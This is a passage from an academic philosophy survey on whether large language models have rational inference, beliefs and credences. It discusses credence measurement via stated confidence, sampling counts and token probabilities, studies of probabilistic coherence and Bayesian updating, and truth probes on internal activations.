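Here a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from support or entail the belief it arrives at. The first premise therefore allows for the many mistakes that people make in psychologists' reasoning tests, and it is meant to be true only for the most part. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining an individual who never responds correctly to evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an extraordinarily irrational one.

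The second premise depends on what a model's evidence is about. Stoljar and Zhang think that if a model had beliefs, its starting beliefs would be about patterns of words, such as that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is". If the model concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing words with the things they stand for. It might also draw correct conclusions about words, but it would then be rational only about words.

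This premise is doubtful. If a city is called the capital in most books, that is good evidence that it is the capital. The inference requires believing that such books are generally reliable, but it is unclear why a system that can form beliefs about word patterns couldn't form that belief too. The premise also assumes that none of the model's starting beliefs could be about the world itself. If you tell a chatbot that every train on a line stops at Leeds and ask about the next train on that line, it will conclude that the train stops there, which is a mistake only if the chatbot's premises are about words.

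Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, attack the first premise instead. They argue that someone who is irrational makes incorrect inferences, and that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Since making inferences is a way of thinking, language models would be thinking if they were irrational.

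They check this against three very different theories of inference. According to Paul Boghossian, a person who infers a conclusion from a premise takes the premise to support the conclusion. She can take it to do so even when it doesn't, just as someone can see a straight stick as bent.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that an inference can be much simpler and needn't be conscious. In their view, the mind contains representations with parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and built-in rules move it from one representation to another based on the form of those representations. One such rule takes you from "it rained" and "if it rained, the ground is wet" to "the ground is wet". A mind could also have a bad rule that takes you from "the ground is wet" and the same conditional to "it rained", in which case it would infer badly by design. It can also have a good rule but rarely follow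 it because other processes interfere.

Cameron Buckner intends his theory to cover animals and babies, who may have no sentence-like representations. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. A lioness infers from the situation's resemblance to earlier ones that this giraffe is safe to attack. She has made an inference even if the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe and it kicks her in the head.

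All three theories allow a particular inference to be incorrect. In Stoljar and Zhang's more extreme imagined case, the individual never infers correctly, and we may wonder what makes its transitions inferences at all. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can answer that it has bad rules built in. An interpretationist who accepts Davidson's principle of charity can't give this answer, since no interpretation would make such an individual mostly right. So the first premise is much more plausible if having a mind depends on being interpretable than if it depends on internal machinery.

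### Inference and association

Although Gottlieb and colleagues reject Stoljar and Zhang's argument, they doubt that language models make inferences. In their view, if models think at all, they probably only associate. In an association, one thought activates another directly, without a rule, as "salt" makes people think of "pepper". Associating lawyers with dishonesty isn't the same as thinking that lawyers are dishonest, and it is neither correct nor incorrect reasoning. A purely associative mind would therefore be arational in this respect.

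Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish associations from inferences by what can change them. If you get sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish soaked in lye, the smell may make you feel sick for years, and learning that someone had poisoned that portion won't help. Psychologists can weaken an association by extinction, which means repeatedly presenting one thing without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell will stop if the bell rings often enough without food. Psychologists can also use counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to something, as when an electric shock teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a transition between thoughts is probably an association if only these methods, and not reasons, can change it directly.

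They then consider four ways of changing what a model does:

| Method | Example | Their classification |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model that always continued "sleep" with "furiously" reads Wikipedia and switches to "peacefully" | Extinction |
| Finetuning on human ratings | Low ratings stop a model from telling users that their questions are stupid | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting, such as how randomly the program samples tokens | The model gives more varied answers to "Where is Paris?" | Indirect, like putting electrodes in a brain |
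| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a rational change |

The comparison with extinction suits a toy model trained on only one sentence. It suits the cake model less well, because training on English documents also changed its answers in Korean. An associationist can say that the training linked concepts rather than words. But a mere link between cakes and 450°F wouldn't determine whether the model treated that temperature as one to use or one to avoid, and the model used it as an oven setting. Gottlieb and colleagues allow for associations between whole thoughts, which would avoid this problem, but then the model would need a great many separate links to produce all the consequences.

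How a system learned to do something doesn't determine how it does it now. A teacher can use praise and low marks to drill a pupil in long division until the pupil follows a rule. The pupil's method is not an association, because if the teacher explained a mistake in it, the pupil would stop making that mistake. The argument about language models therefore depends mainly on whether explaining a mistake to them in conversation can also correct it.

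Gottlieb and colleagues admit that chatting looks like the best candidate for rational change. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will pair 4 with 9, as if it had worked out the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like learning, and not much like learning by association, but they deny that the prompt gives the model a reason in the relevant sense. A fact can be someone's reason for changing her mind only if she believes it, and they take a model's beliefs to be in its weights. Chatting doesn't change the weights, so they conclude that nothing a user says can become one of the model's beliefs or its reason for anything.

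The weak point is the claim that the model could acquire a belief only through a change in its weights. This may be true of standing beliefs, but people, even those with severe amnesia, can also reason from judgements they are making at the moment. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count such judgements as thoughts. Chalmers suggests that a model's active judgements are in its activations, which change during a chat. Gottlieb and colleagues need a reason other than the unchanged weights to exclude these judgements.

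They also consider whether a prompt could change a model rationally by directing its attention. On the account they use, attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced employer concludes that certain details on a CV matter most and so focuses on them. We would have to know whether the model makes inferences before we could apply this account, so it doesn't help settle the question.

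A better test would be to give a model either a good reason to change its answer or a bad one of equal length on the same subject, and see whether only the good reason works. Existing results are mixed. Some of the newer models in Sokol and colleagues' study responded differently to emotional appeals and sceptical arguments, so the content of what the user said made a difference. But the simulated searches in Slocum and colleagues' study were about as persuasive when they returned falsehoods as when they returned truths. This is still compatible with rationality, because people also accept false reports from sources they have no reason to distrust. Neither study was designed to compare good arguments with bad ones.

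Buckner's theory poses a further problem for Gottlieb and colleagues. He treats inference as a particularly refined kind of association, with no sharp line between the two. If Buckner is right, a model could associate and infer at the same time. Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge that the line may not be perfectly sharp, and their conclusion leaves open whether models have beliefs. But if a model could only associate, its beliefs would lack the inferential integration that Stich required. The question "Why do you believe that?" would then have only a causal answer, such as that certain words often occur together, which could not justify the belief.

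### Which models are answerable to truth

Some philosophers think that the norms of belief prevent language models from having beliefs, however well the models respond to reasons. Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, distinguishes three views of these norms. The first is that belief has no norms. The second is that it has a norm, but one that is trivial or merely part of the concept of belief. The third, normativism, is that the norm has real force. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either of the last two views is correct, the structure of language models makes them incapable of having beliefs or intentions.

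The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and colleagues offer a way to resist this conclusion in *Are language models rational?* Their reply is better than denying that belief has norms at all, because they accept that truth is the standard for belief and ask whether a model's states could come to have that standard. They conclude that the answer depends on the model.

Hofweber and colleagues begin with a model that has had only pretraining. Its internal states are supposed to help it predict text. Suppose it develops a picture of the world that is simpler than the truth but makes it better at predicting its training text. This picture would be false but would still serve its purpose, whereas a false belief is defective just because it is false. They therefore conclude that a pretrained model's states generally aren't beliefs, even if those states represent the world.

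Posttraining can give the same states a new function. If human raters reward true answers, the states that produce these answers are supposed to be accurate as well as to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera could have a similar effect, and so could pretraining it on texts that someone has chosen for their truth. Texts that just happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the norm depends on what the states are for. Schnurr (2017) classifies views that base the norm of belief on function as teleo-functionalism, in contrast to views that base it on the believer's intentions. On a functional view, the norm can apply to a model's states even if the model doesn't intend to be right.

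Raters can only reward what they think is true, so perhaps the model's states are only supposed to match the raters' opinions. Hofweber and colleagues recognise this problem and note that a similar one arises for cameras and human senses, which show how things appear. A more serious difficulty is that truth can also be a standard for things that have no beliefs, such as an atlas, so having that standard can't be sufficient for belief. Shah and Velleman's other condition explains the difference, because an atlas doesn't respond to evidence.

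The demand for coherence also applies differently to pretrained models and models finetuned for truthfulness. People should avoid contradictory beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A pretrained model learns from texts that constantly contradict each other, so it would be odd to count it as a fault when the model reproduces those contradictions. Once posttraining has given the model's states the function of being true, contradictions become a fault, because at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false. Hofweber and colleagues extend this reasoning to credences. They conclude that pretrained models are generally arational, while models finetuned for truthfulness can be rational or irrational.

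It may still be hard to tell which of these a finetuned model is. If it contradicts itself, it may be falling short of the coherence that posttraining encourages, or it may be copying incoherent text, as pretraining taught it to do. Hofweber and colleagues suggest pretraining models on text with a known amount of inconsistency, and report that in an experiment of this kind, a model's probabilities reflected how inconsistent its training text was. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect on the model. But a system that only copied its training text would show the same pattern, so the experiment needs a comparison with models finetuned for truthfulness.

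In 2024, Hofweber and colleagues thought that norms about revising beliefs did not yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what could count as evidence for a model. They regarded retraining a model or editing its weights as an external change rather than a response to reasons. But many models can now search the web or run a program before they answer. If a model gets a sum wrong, runs a program that gives the right answer and then repeats its original one, it is natural to criticize it for ignoring the evidence, and this criticism would make no sense if the model were arational.

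## Degrees of belief and their coherence

If a model runs a program that shows its answer to a sum is wrong, it should change the answer. Most evidence is weaker and should only make a believer somewhat more or less confident. To judge how well a model responds to such evidence, we need to know its credences, or how confident it was, before and after receiving it.

### Two ideas of credence

Suppose you have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain, and you take an umbrella. On the mentalist view, your credence is a psychological state that, together with your wish to stay dry, causes you to take the umbrella. On the behaviourist view, your credence is only a formal construct from economics that a theorist works out from your choices.

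In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's degrees of belief from their preferences between acts. He treated each act as a list of outcomes, one for each possible state of the world. If you prefer a ticket that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads, you presumably think rain is more likely than heads. A theorist can then measure your credence in rain as precisely as she likes by offering you choices between the rain ticket and £10 lotteries with other chances of winning.

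This works only if your preferences satisfy certain axioms. One is transitivity, which means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Another is the sure-thing principle, which means that your choice between two acts doesn't depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Savage proved that if your preferences satisfy all his axioms, exactly one set of credences represents you as maximising expected utility.

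Mentalists and behaviourists disagree about people who break the axioms. If your preferences are circular, no set of credences represents them, so a strict behaviourist has to say that you have no credences. A mentalist can say that you have credences but choose badly.

According to Keeling and Street, researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean them in the mentalist sense, as psychological states. Such claims can be true only if computers, and not just brains, can realise states of this kind. Someone could accept that they can and still deny that computers can be conscious. Keeling and Street doubt that any of the three main ways of reading a credence from a model's output reliably detects such a state.

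### Asking for a number

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask it how confident it is that, say, Fincher directed Fight Club. If it answers "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street object that the program picks each token at random, so the model might have answered "90%" if asked again. Even if the model has a credence, chance determines whether a single answer matches it.

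Researchers can work around this problem by asking the model 100 times. If nearly all the answers fall between 93% and 97%, Keeling and Street find it plausible that the model is about 95% sure, since a person's reports might vary in the same way.

If a model reports nearly the same confidence for every answer, we can't use its ratings to tell which answers it is surer of. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging authors' ages and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4's ratings averaged 88 and hardly varied between questions. Claude Fable 5 was only very slightly more confident when it was right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The ratings were a better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was correct. This doesn't show that the reports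 were insincere, because people can be sincerely overconfident.

### Counting answers

Researchers can also ask the model 100 times who directed the film and count the answers. If it names Fincher 95 times, they take its credence that he directed the film to be about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they take its credence in Fincher to be about 0.4.

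The trouble is that these counts depend on settings that the user chooses. The network first computes a score called a logit for each token, and the softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(x<sub>k</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(x<sub>i</sub>/T)

Here x<sub>k</sub> is the logit of token k, exp(x) means e<sup>x</sup>, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the user can set. Suppose there are only two answers, with logits of 2 and 1. The first answer has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. If the model has a credence, it is presumably encoded in the weights, which don't change with the temperature.

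Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With p = 0.7 and a temperature of 1, the program in this example would keep only the first answer and give it every time.

Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and top-p sampling with p = 1. Training typically uses a temperature of 1, and setting p to 1 keeps every token, so the program samples from the distribution the model learned. This is a good reason to use these settings for a model that has had only pretraining, but a weaker one for a chatbot, because posttraining has adjusted the probabilities towards answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer answers that sound confident.

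Even the right settings wouldn't explain why the counts should match a credence. Keeling and Street don't know of an explanation, though they leave open that someone could supply one. The comparison with people doesn't help, because someone who is 75% sure that Fincher directed the film and wants to be right will say "Fincher" every time, rather than naming another director a quarter of the time.

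The trials also have to be independent. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model produced a sequence of answers to the same question. Its probabilities drifted at first and became stable only after enough repetitions, so the count would depend on where the researchers started counting.

However, the temperature never changes which of two answers is more probable. If a question has only two possible answers, a larger gap between their logits produces a more uneven split at any given temperature. The counts could therefore show that a model favours its answer more strongly on one such question than on another, even if they can't show that its credence is 0.95.

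### Reading token probabilities

Researchers with access to the network's output probabilities don't need repeated trials. But the network assigns these probabilities to tokens, not propositions, so Keeling and Street look for a "bridge principle" to connect token probabilities to credences.

The simplest principle is that a model's credence that Fincher directed Fight Club equals the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the answer to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" But the model could also agree by saying "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens solves this, but some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle", so the totals for agreement and denial add up to less than 1. Dividing the total for agreement by the combined total for agreement and denial corrects for this. Keeling and Street reply that this ignores tokens such as "probably"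 and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. It is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

Hofweber and colleagues defend this kind of division, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the model's credence in the proposition p, as(p) is the total probability of all replies to the question "Is it the case that p?" that assent to p, and ds(p) is the total probability of all replies that dissent. Replies can be longer than one token, such as "I couldn't agree more."

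Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and other forms of assent together have 0.10, while "No" has 0.12 and other forms of dissent together have 0.08. The remaining 0.10 goes to refusals, hedges and irrelevant replies. The model's credence is then 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Hofweber and colleagues say that counting only "Yes" and "No" may be accurate enough in practice. Here that gives 0.60/0.72, or about 0.83.

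The definition deliberately excludes hedged replies. Someone who says "I am quite sure that p" asserts p and also comments on her own state of mind, and the comment is appropriate only if her credence is high. Keeping such comments out of the definition makes it possible to check whether a model expresses more confidence than it has. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about "probably".

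Keeling and Street also object that a model may give different probabilities if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The Minimal Assent Connection doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on one wording without showing that this wording reveals the model's credence better than others. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the connection also fails for a model that has learned to lie.

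A model that tends to say "yes" would have a high credence in both a proposition and its negation, because the researcher asks about each separately. Hofweber and colleagues accept this consequence. They think a rational believer's two answers should be consistent, but they don't make this part of the definition of credence.

### What coherence requires

Credences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability:

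- no credence is below 0;
- a proposition that is certain to be true has a credence of 1;
- if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

A proposition and its negation can't both be true, and one of them has to be, so the credences in them must add up to 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each, and will pay up to 60p for a bet on either that returns £1 if it wins. If it buys both bets at 60p, it pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whichever one wins, so it is certain to lose 20p.

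| | Bet on the claim | Bet on its negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £0.60 | £0.60 | £1.20 |
| Return if the claim is true | £1.00 | £0 | £1.00 |
| Return if the claim is false | £0 | £1.00 | £1.00 |

The model loses 20p whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The philosopher James Joyce argued for coherence on the basis of accuracy rather than betting. One measure of how far credences are from the truth is the Brier score, which counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the credences. Credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation score 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.52, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each score 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent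 alternative that is certain to be more accurate. Hofweber and colleagues think that this argument applies to models finetuned for truthfulness just as it does to people.

Bayes' rule describes how credences should change with evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

The prior, P(H), is your credence in a hypothesis H before you get the evidence E, and the posterior, P(H | E), is your credence in H afterwards. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a disease. A test is positive for 80% of people who have it and 20% of people who don't. The probability of a positive result is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so after a positive result the doctor's credence should be 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

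### Testing models for coherence

Researchers tested language models against these rules before the current generation of chatbots appeared. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson treated neural language models as "epistemic agents" whose degrees of belief can be more or less rational.

Later work has tested more capable models. One method uses sums that must equal zero for any coherent believer, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models' judgments often failed such tests and deviated systematically in ways that resembled human errors.

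*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' answers to forecasting questions about politics, economics and technology. The answers were often incoherent when each probability came from a separate conversation, but stronger models were mostly coherent when they gave all the probabilities in one chat. The single chat is an easier test because it includes the model's earlier answers, so after giving a claim 60%, the model only has to subtract from 100 to get a coherent probability for the negation.

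*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested how models from five families, all with only pretraining, respond to evidence. The larger and more capable models were more consistent with Bayes' rule. According to Hofweber and colleagues, models with only pretraining generally have no obligation to be coherent. If they are right, a model can become more coherent without having truth as its standard.

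Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence and measured the inconsistency of each using the information processing gap. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

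The medical test shows how this could happen. Suppose only 5% of healthy people actually test positive, so the correct posterior is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8. A model that wrongly puts this figure at 20% should, given that estimate, have a credence of 0.5. If it answers 0.7 instead, it has broken Bayes' rule but is closer to the correct posterior. Perhaps it learned something about the test that affects its final judgment but not its estimate of the false positive rate.

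Not all departures from Bayes' rule are useful. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* that models updated so badly that their priors were often better than their posteriors, even though the posteriors used more information.

### Whether stated credences guide decisions

Pal and colleagues also asked models how confident they were about open questions on a prediction market, where people trade bets on future events, and checked whether the models bet accordingly. If a bet that pays £1 costs 40p, a model with a credence of 0.6 should buy it. In many cases, the models bet in the wrong direction. Deferring to the market price might explain why a model didn't bet, but not why it bet against its own stated view.

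*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Models decided whether to accept contracts to attempt tasks, and their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. In one conversation, they described a patient and asked the model for the probability of a disease. In another, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one with minimal reasoning and one with a lot, on 200 cases from each of four subjects (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children).

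Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probability reflected all the information about the patient that affected its decision. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% probability of having a disease but diagnoses it in only some of them, and those patients turn out to have it more often than the others. The model's decisions must then depend on information that its stated probability leaves out. The researchers found evidence of this in all 16 combinations of model and subject.

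The decisions usually added only a little information about the disease beyond the stated probabilities. The researchers predicted which patients had the disease, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. On average, adding the decision reduced the error by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

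They also checked whether the models' choices shifted in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. The evidence was weaker in six others, and Llama 4 Scout's choices violated the pattern in the fever cases.

Random error in the stated probabilities may explain some of the missing information. If a model has a single credence and its stated probabilities scatter around it at random, a decision based on that credence will contain information that any one report lacks. The model would then fail the test even though its reports and decisions are based on the same credence. Smolin and Wilder allowed for this scatter and found that capable models' stated probabilities are fairly good measurements of whatever drives their decisions.

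Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model has the credences it reports. Yamin and colleagues say it would show only that the model behaves like a roughly rational agent with those credences, and a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

They also tested the same models for coherence. If half of all patients have a certain symptom, the overall probability of disease should be halfway between the probability with the symptom and the probability without it. The models typically broke rules like this much more than a standard statistical program did, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the coherence tests. A model's stated credences can therefore guide its decisions fairly well without being coherent.

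### What the logits measure

Counts of a model's answers can reveal a credence only if the logits that determine those counts reflect the strength of the model's evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using methods from research on animals. For example, they showed models two patches and asked which had the higher contrast. They measured the gap between the logits of the two answers.

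If the gap reflects the strength of the model's evidence, it should be larger when the model is right than when it is wrong, even among equally difficult pictures. Because a model always computes the same logits for the same picture, the researchers varied irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the patches, while keeping the contrast the same.

The gap should also change differently for right and wrong answers as the pictures get easier. Easy pictures usually give strong evidence for the right answer, so confidence in right answers should rise. When a model gets an easy picture wrong, its evidence probably favors the wrong answer only slightly, so confidence in wrong answers should fall.

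Both predictions held for Qwen 2.5 7B on contrast, size and shape. They also held for three other models, except that Gemma 3's confidence in wrong answers on contrast stayed flat rather than falling. Qwen showed the same pattern when it compared the populations of two cities from memory, although it got only 62% of the comparisons right.

Kumaran and colleagues then let the model withdraw its answers about contrast, and told it to keep only those it judged at least 60% likely to be right. It withdrew 87.7% of them, mostly those with smaller gaps, and 99.95% of the answers it kept were correct. However, 91.2% of the withdrawn answers were also correct. A model that had accurate credences and followed the instruction would have kept most of them. The model's confidence ranked the answers sensibly, but it didn't apply the 60% threshold correctly.

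These results suggest why answer counts might depend on the model's evidence, at least in simple tasks, which helps with the question that Keeling and Street left open. But they don't show that the gap between the logits represents a probability. Kumaran and colleagues say it could represent only the strength of the evidence, without accounting for its reliability. When they used blurred pictures and more complicated questions, the gap still helped predict which answers were right, but confidence in wrong answers no longer fell as the pictures got clearer. They regard this result as inconclusive because nobody knows what evidence the model uses in such cases.

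They also cite recent work suggesting that a model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence implied by its logits, and that each affects its behaviour independently. If so, a mentalist would have to say which is the model's credence, or accept that neither alone is.

### What incoherence shows

If a model assigns a probability of 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation, it may not have a credence in the claim at all, its credences may be incoherent, or the researchers may have measured them badly.

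People also have incoherent degrees of belief, and we still attribute beliefs to them. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, who had been politically active as a student. Most of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the priors, likelihoods and posteriors that people and two language models reported. Neither the people nor the models gave the posteriors that their priors and likelihoods implied. The models' posteriors were consistently too low, but their errors were generally smaller than people's. Anyone who says that such errors rule out credences in a model has to say the same about people. A strict follower of Savage might accept this, but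 a behaviourist can allow for agents who are only roughly rational, as Yamin and colleagues do.

To check for bad measurement, researchers can repeat the questions and average the answers. If the model's credence in a claim is 0.5 and its answers scatter evenly around that, it might once answer 60% for both the claim and its negation, but the averages will add up to 100%. If both averages stay at 60%, something other than chance is raising them, possibly a habit of agreeing with the question. The researchers could check for this by asking the model to choose between the claim and its negation. Averaging works less well for claims that the model considers nearly impossible. If its credence is 0.01, its answers can be much too high but only slightly too low, so the average will be too high.

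If the two figures pass these checks and the model acts on them, for example by buying both bets, we can fairly call its credences incoherent. If its answer instead varies between 20% and 90% depending on the wording, and none of these figures predicts what it does, we have no reason to attribute a credence in that claim to it, though it may still have credences about other things.

A model's coherence also depends on how it was trained. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly, using questions chosen so that ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. The most advanced models rarely contradicted themselves. Models finetuned on a narrow task often did, so experiments on such models may exaggerate how incoherent ordinary chatbots are.

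A model's degrees of confidence could also be less precise than numbers. Keeling and Street point out that a state could be belief-like without involving a number. The model that withdrew too many of its answers could rank them by confidence without having an accurate probability for each. People may often be in a similar position. You can be surer that Fincher directed Fight Club than that it came out in 1999, even if nothing about you settles whether your credence that he directed it is 0.93 or 0.95. "More confident in Fincher than in the date" could likewise be true of such a model, even though "93% confident" is more precise than anything in it.

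## Internal representations that do the work of belief

We have to look inside a model to find out whether anything in it corresponds to "more confident in Fincher than in the date". Representationalists think the same is true of belief in general, since they take beliefs to be internal representations that play a certain role. Nobody can yet look for these representations in much detail in a person, but researchers who have a model's weights can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again.

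### Content and role

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that having an attitude to a proposition means standing in a certain functional relation to a mental representation of it. Philosophers often illustrate this with boxes. If you believe that it is raining, you have a representation meaning "it is raining" in your belief box, and if you want it to rain, you have the same representation in your desire box. Each box stands for a functional role (what typically produces the representation and what it causes), not a place in the brain. Seeing rain puts the representation in your belief box, where it combines with your wish to stay dry and makes you take an umbrella. In a farmer's desire box, the same representation might make him seed the clouds.

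A belief therefore needs both content and the right role. Ned Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, seems to have neither, because nothing in it stands for the things under discussion. Fodor also thought that mental representations have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. A neural network's activations are lists of numbers with no obvious parts of this kind, but a representationalist can hold that beliefs are representations with a particular role without holding that they are structured like sentences.

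### What makes a list of numbers about something

Goldstein and Levinstein apply several theories of content to language models and argue that the models do well on all of them.

According to informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested for this in 2023 with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. They trained a language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

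Beliefs can be mistaken, which is hard to explain in terms of information alone. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that a square is black only if the square is certain to be black, given the state and suitable background conditions. A state that represented only the information it carried could therefore never be wrong. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that the information a state carries while the system is learning determines what it represents afterwards.

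Fodor proposed a causal solution to the same problem. Zebras make you think "zebra", but so might a mule with painted stripes. The thought is still about zebras because the mule causes it only because zebras do, while zebras would cause it even if painted mules didn't. The causal chain from zebras to a model trained only on text runs through the people who wrote about zebras. Goldstein and Levinstein think such a chain may be enough for the model to represent zebras. They also point out that a barometer's reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

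Structural theories compare representations to maps, whose parts stand in the same relations as the places they represent. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. Given examples only for north and east, the model could also answer for south and west, so its concepts of the four directions seem to have the right relations to each other. But many things can share a structure, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't determine which of them a state represents.

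Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept these states because they helped toads catch flies. A toad that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as similar to evolutionary selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. If tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves, a state can have the function of tracking the board even though the developers trained the model only to predict moves. Hofweber and colleagues could agree, since they accept that a pretrained model's states represent the world and deny only that this makes them beliefs.

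However, later work on the Othello model suggests that it chooses moves partly with thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions on content to some degree. Showing that a state has content is therefore easier than showing that it plays the role of a belief, which Fodor also required. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a state plays this role if it stops guiding the model whenever the prompt changes.

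### How to train a truth probe

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for an internal representation of truth. This is a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. The mark would play roughly the same role as Fodor's belief box, separating what the model accepts from what it merely represents.

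One reason given for looking inside models was that there was so little behaviour to go on. In 2024, a model couldn't collect its winnings from a bet, and it wasn't clear that it had preferences. This reason is weaker now that models carry out long programming tasks and Smolin and Wilder have predicted models' decisions from the probabilities the models stated. But researchers still have far better access to a model's internals than to a person's.

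The usual tool is a truth probe. The researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. The probe receives only these numbers and never sees the sentence. A simple probe computes

Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

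Here x is the list of activations, and w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. An algorithm adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the output is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there were two, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) would give w · x = 2.5 and a probability of 92%. One with activations (−0.5, 1) would give −2 and a probability of 12%.

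The researchers then test the probe on statements they left out of its training. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain something that correlates with the truth of those statements. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

### Accuracy and coherence

Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs well, and true beliefs can explain this better than false ones. The condition excludes, for example, a representation of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, which could be consistent but would treat it as true that Holmes lived in Baker Street.

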